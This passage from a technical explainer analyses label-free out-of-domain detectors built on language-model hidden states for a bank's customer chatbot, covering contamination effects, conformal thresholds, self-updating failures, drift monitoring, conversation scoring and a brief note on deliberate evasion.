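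Suppose a share ε of the training texts belongs to an off-topic group whose centre lies δ standard deviations from the in-domain mean in one direction. If the group has the same spread as the in-domain texts, it moves the estimated mean by εδ and raises the estimated variance from 1 to 1 + ε(1 − ε)δ². The group's centre then has a squared distance in that direction of

(1 − ε)²δ² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)δ²).

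With δ = 10 and no contamination, this value is 100. With 3% contamination (ε = 0.03), it falls to 94.1/3.91 ≈ 24. For BERT, in-domain squared distances have a standard deviation of about 39 even with a perfectly estimated covariance matrix, so the detector could often recognise the group without contamination but would mostly miss it with 3%. A group further away would be hardly any easier to detect, because the value can never exceed (1 − ε)/ε, which is about 32 here.

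If the held-out texts are contaminated with OOD texts, the threshold will be too high. For example, if 30 of 1,000 held-out texts are OOD and have the highest scores, only 20 of the 970 in-domain texts score above a threshold set at the 950th-lowest score. The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to about 2%, but the detector also misses more OOD inputs. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves that contamination lowers the false-alarm rate as long as outliers tend to score higher than legitimate data. If outliers tend to score lower, the rate can rise above its target.

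Deleting the held-out texts with the highest scores removes unusual legitimate texts along with outliers and makes the threshold too low. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person inspect the 50 highest-scoring items and remove only the real outliers. The table shows their average results on six image tests with 3% contamination and a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Held-out set | False-alarm rate | Outliers caught, relative to the contaminated set |
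|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, left as it is | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Highest 3% of scores deleted | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| Top 50 inspected, outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.55 |
| 50 random items inspected, outliers removed | 0.0% | 0.00 |

Inspecting 50 items gave almost the same result as using a perfectly clean set. Putting the same effort into a random sample was useless, because with 50 items or fewer no p-value can be as low as 0.01. The experiments used images and tables of numbers, so the gains may differ for text. Inspection also means the method is no longer strictly label-free, although deciding whether 50 messages belong to the domain is far less work than labelling thousands by intent.

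Inspecting the held-out set does not change the fitted mean and covariance matrix, so the developer should also look through the highest-scoring training texts and then refit. A random sample of the training texts is also worth reading, because a large off-topic group may score low, as the calculation above shows.

### Drift in legitimate use

If customers start asking about a new product, their messages will look unusual to the detector even though the bank wants to answer them. The false-alarm rate then rises, even if the threshold was right at first.

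#### Can the detector update itself?

Some detectors update themselves by adding incoming inputs to a stored collection, using their own decisions as labels. Balachandran shows how this can go wrong when the detector adds the most unusual-looking share of each batch to a collection of OOD examples. If a batch contains no OOD inputs, the detector adds legitimate inputs to that collection. Similar legitimate inputs then look more like OOD examples, so the detector adds more of them.

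Let ρ be the share of the collection that is legitimate, and suppose that the chance of the next addition being legitimate is a + bρ. If b < 1, the share settles at

ρ* = a / (1 − b),

or at 1 if this is larger. The measured values of b were about 0.95, so a = 0.02 would lead to a collection that is 40% legitimate and a = 0.05 to one that is entirely legitimate.

Across 96 combinations of model and data, a detector that automatically added inputs to its in-domain data lost 16.3 AUROC points on average when out-of-domain inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the traffic. When the experiment was repeated with new random seeds, the loss was 11.4 points. Checking additions against a fixed reserve of in-domain data prevented the collapse. But even adding thousands of correctly identified in-domain inputs changed AUROC by less than half a point, so automatic updating may bring little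 benefit.

#### Updating only the threshold

A safer option is to keep the score fixed and reset its threshold from recent traffic. If the developer assumes that at most 1% of inputs are OOD, the detector can flag the highest 4.95% of scores and wrongly flag no more than 5% of in-domain inputs. For example, at least 9,900 of 10,000 inputs would be in-domain, and the detector would flag 495. Even if all 495 were in-domain, they would be at most 5% of the in-domain inputs. Balachandran uses this principle with an allowance for sampling error.

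The price is that the detector misses more when OOD inputs are frequent, and some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 inputs look exactly like the most unusual 5% of ordinary in-domain messages. Together with the 495 ordinary messages of that kind, they form a group of 595. There are two possibilities:

- The 100 are legitimate messages about a new product. All 10,000 inputs are then in-domain, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm limit may flag at most 500 of the 595.
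- The 100 are OOD. The texts are the same, so a detector without labels has to treat them the same way and can catch only 500/595, or 84%, of them on average.

If ambiguous inputs made up 10% of the traffic, the limit would be 500/1,450, or 34%. Balachandran proves the general formula, α/(π + α(1 − π)), where π is the share of ambiguous inputs. Better hidden states could make fewer inputs ambiguous, but classifying the rest requires information from outside the texts.

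*ASAT* (2025) uses feedback from people who review some of the inputs to update both the score and the threshold. It limits the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, not the false-alarm rate, and accepts as many in-domain inputs as it can within that limit. Its guarantee assumes that the distribution of OOD inputs doesn't change and that the reviewers make no mistakes.

#### Monitoring for drift

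The simplest warning sign is a change in the daily share of flagged inputs. With 1,000 in-domain inputs a day and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector would flag 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 90 flags would be a clear warning. With 100 inputs a day, it would flag 5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2, so even 10 flags could be due to chance.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports a similar problem with general-purpose drift monitors tested on a table of census records. One common measure, the population stability index, compares how many records fall into each range of values. It raised frequent false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 records.

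Combining all the day's p-values into one test is also risky, because they all depend on the same held-out texts. Bates and colleagues show this for Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. When there are three times as many new inputs as held-out texts, and large numbers of both, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. Bates and colleagues also give a corrected version of the test.

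### Long inputs and conversations

Averages over many tokens vary less than averages over a few, so short messages tend to have more scattered vectors. A single threshold may flag too many short messages and too few long ones, even if the overall false-alarm rate is right. Separate thresholds for different length ranges would correct this if each range has enough held-out texts. The developer can also score a long document in sections, as long as the threshold accounts for the number of sections.

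In a conversation, scoring each message alone makes a reply such as "yes, the second one" look out-of-domain. Averaging over the whole conversation can hide an off-topic message. If a 20-token off-topic message follows 480 tokens about banking, it makes up only 4% of the average. One compromise is to let the model process the whole conversation but average only the hidden states of the latest message, which still depend on the earlier messages.

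*Conversational Context Classification* (2026) tests a related approach, a one-class SVM on the hidden states of the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The method assumes that messages that fit a specialised conversation occupy a compact region and that others fall outside it. Whatever score the developer uses, all messages from the same conversation should go in either the training set or the held-out set. Otherwise the held-out messages will resemble the training messages more than a new customer's will.

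### Deliberate evasion

These calculations assume that users don't try to evade the detector. Someone who knows how the detector scores inputs, or can test many wordings, may find an OOD request that gets an ordinary score. The conformal guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it limits only false alarms on in-domain inputs. When Balachandran simulated attackers who made their inputs resemble unusual in-domain data, the false-alarm rate stayed the same but the detector caught fewer attacks. Where a missed input could cause serious harm, the system needs other safeguards too.

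### Is anyone running one?

There appears to be no public account from 2025 or 2026 of a label-free hidden-state detector in a live product, though companies may use them without saying so. The nearest documented systems work differently. Zaera and colleagues describe a deployed intent classifier that handles tens of thousands of user interactions a day, but it needs labelled training data, and they do not describe the out-of-scope step they add to it as deployed. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* recommends a prompted language model for its production setting, where the list of intents changes between customers and labelled data are scarce.
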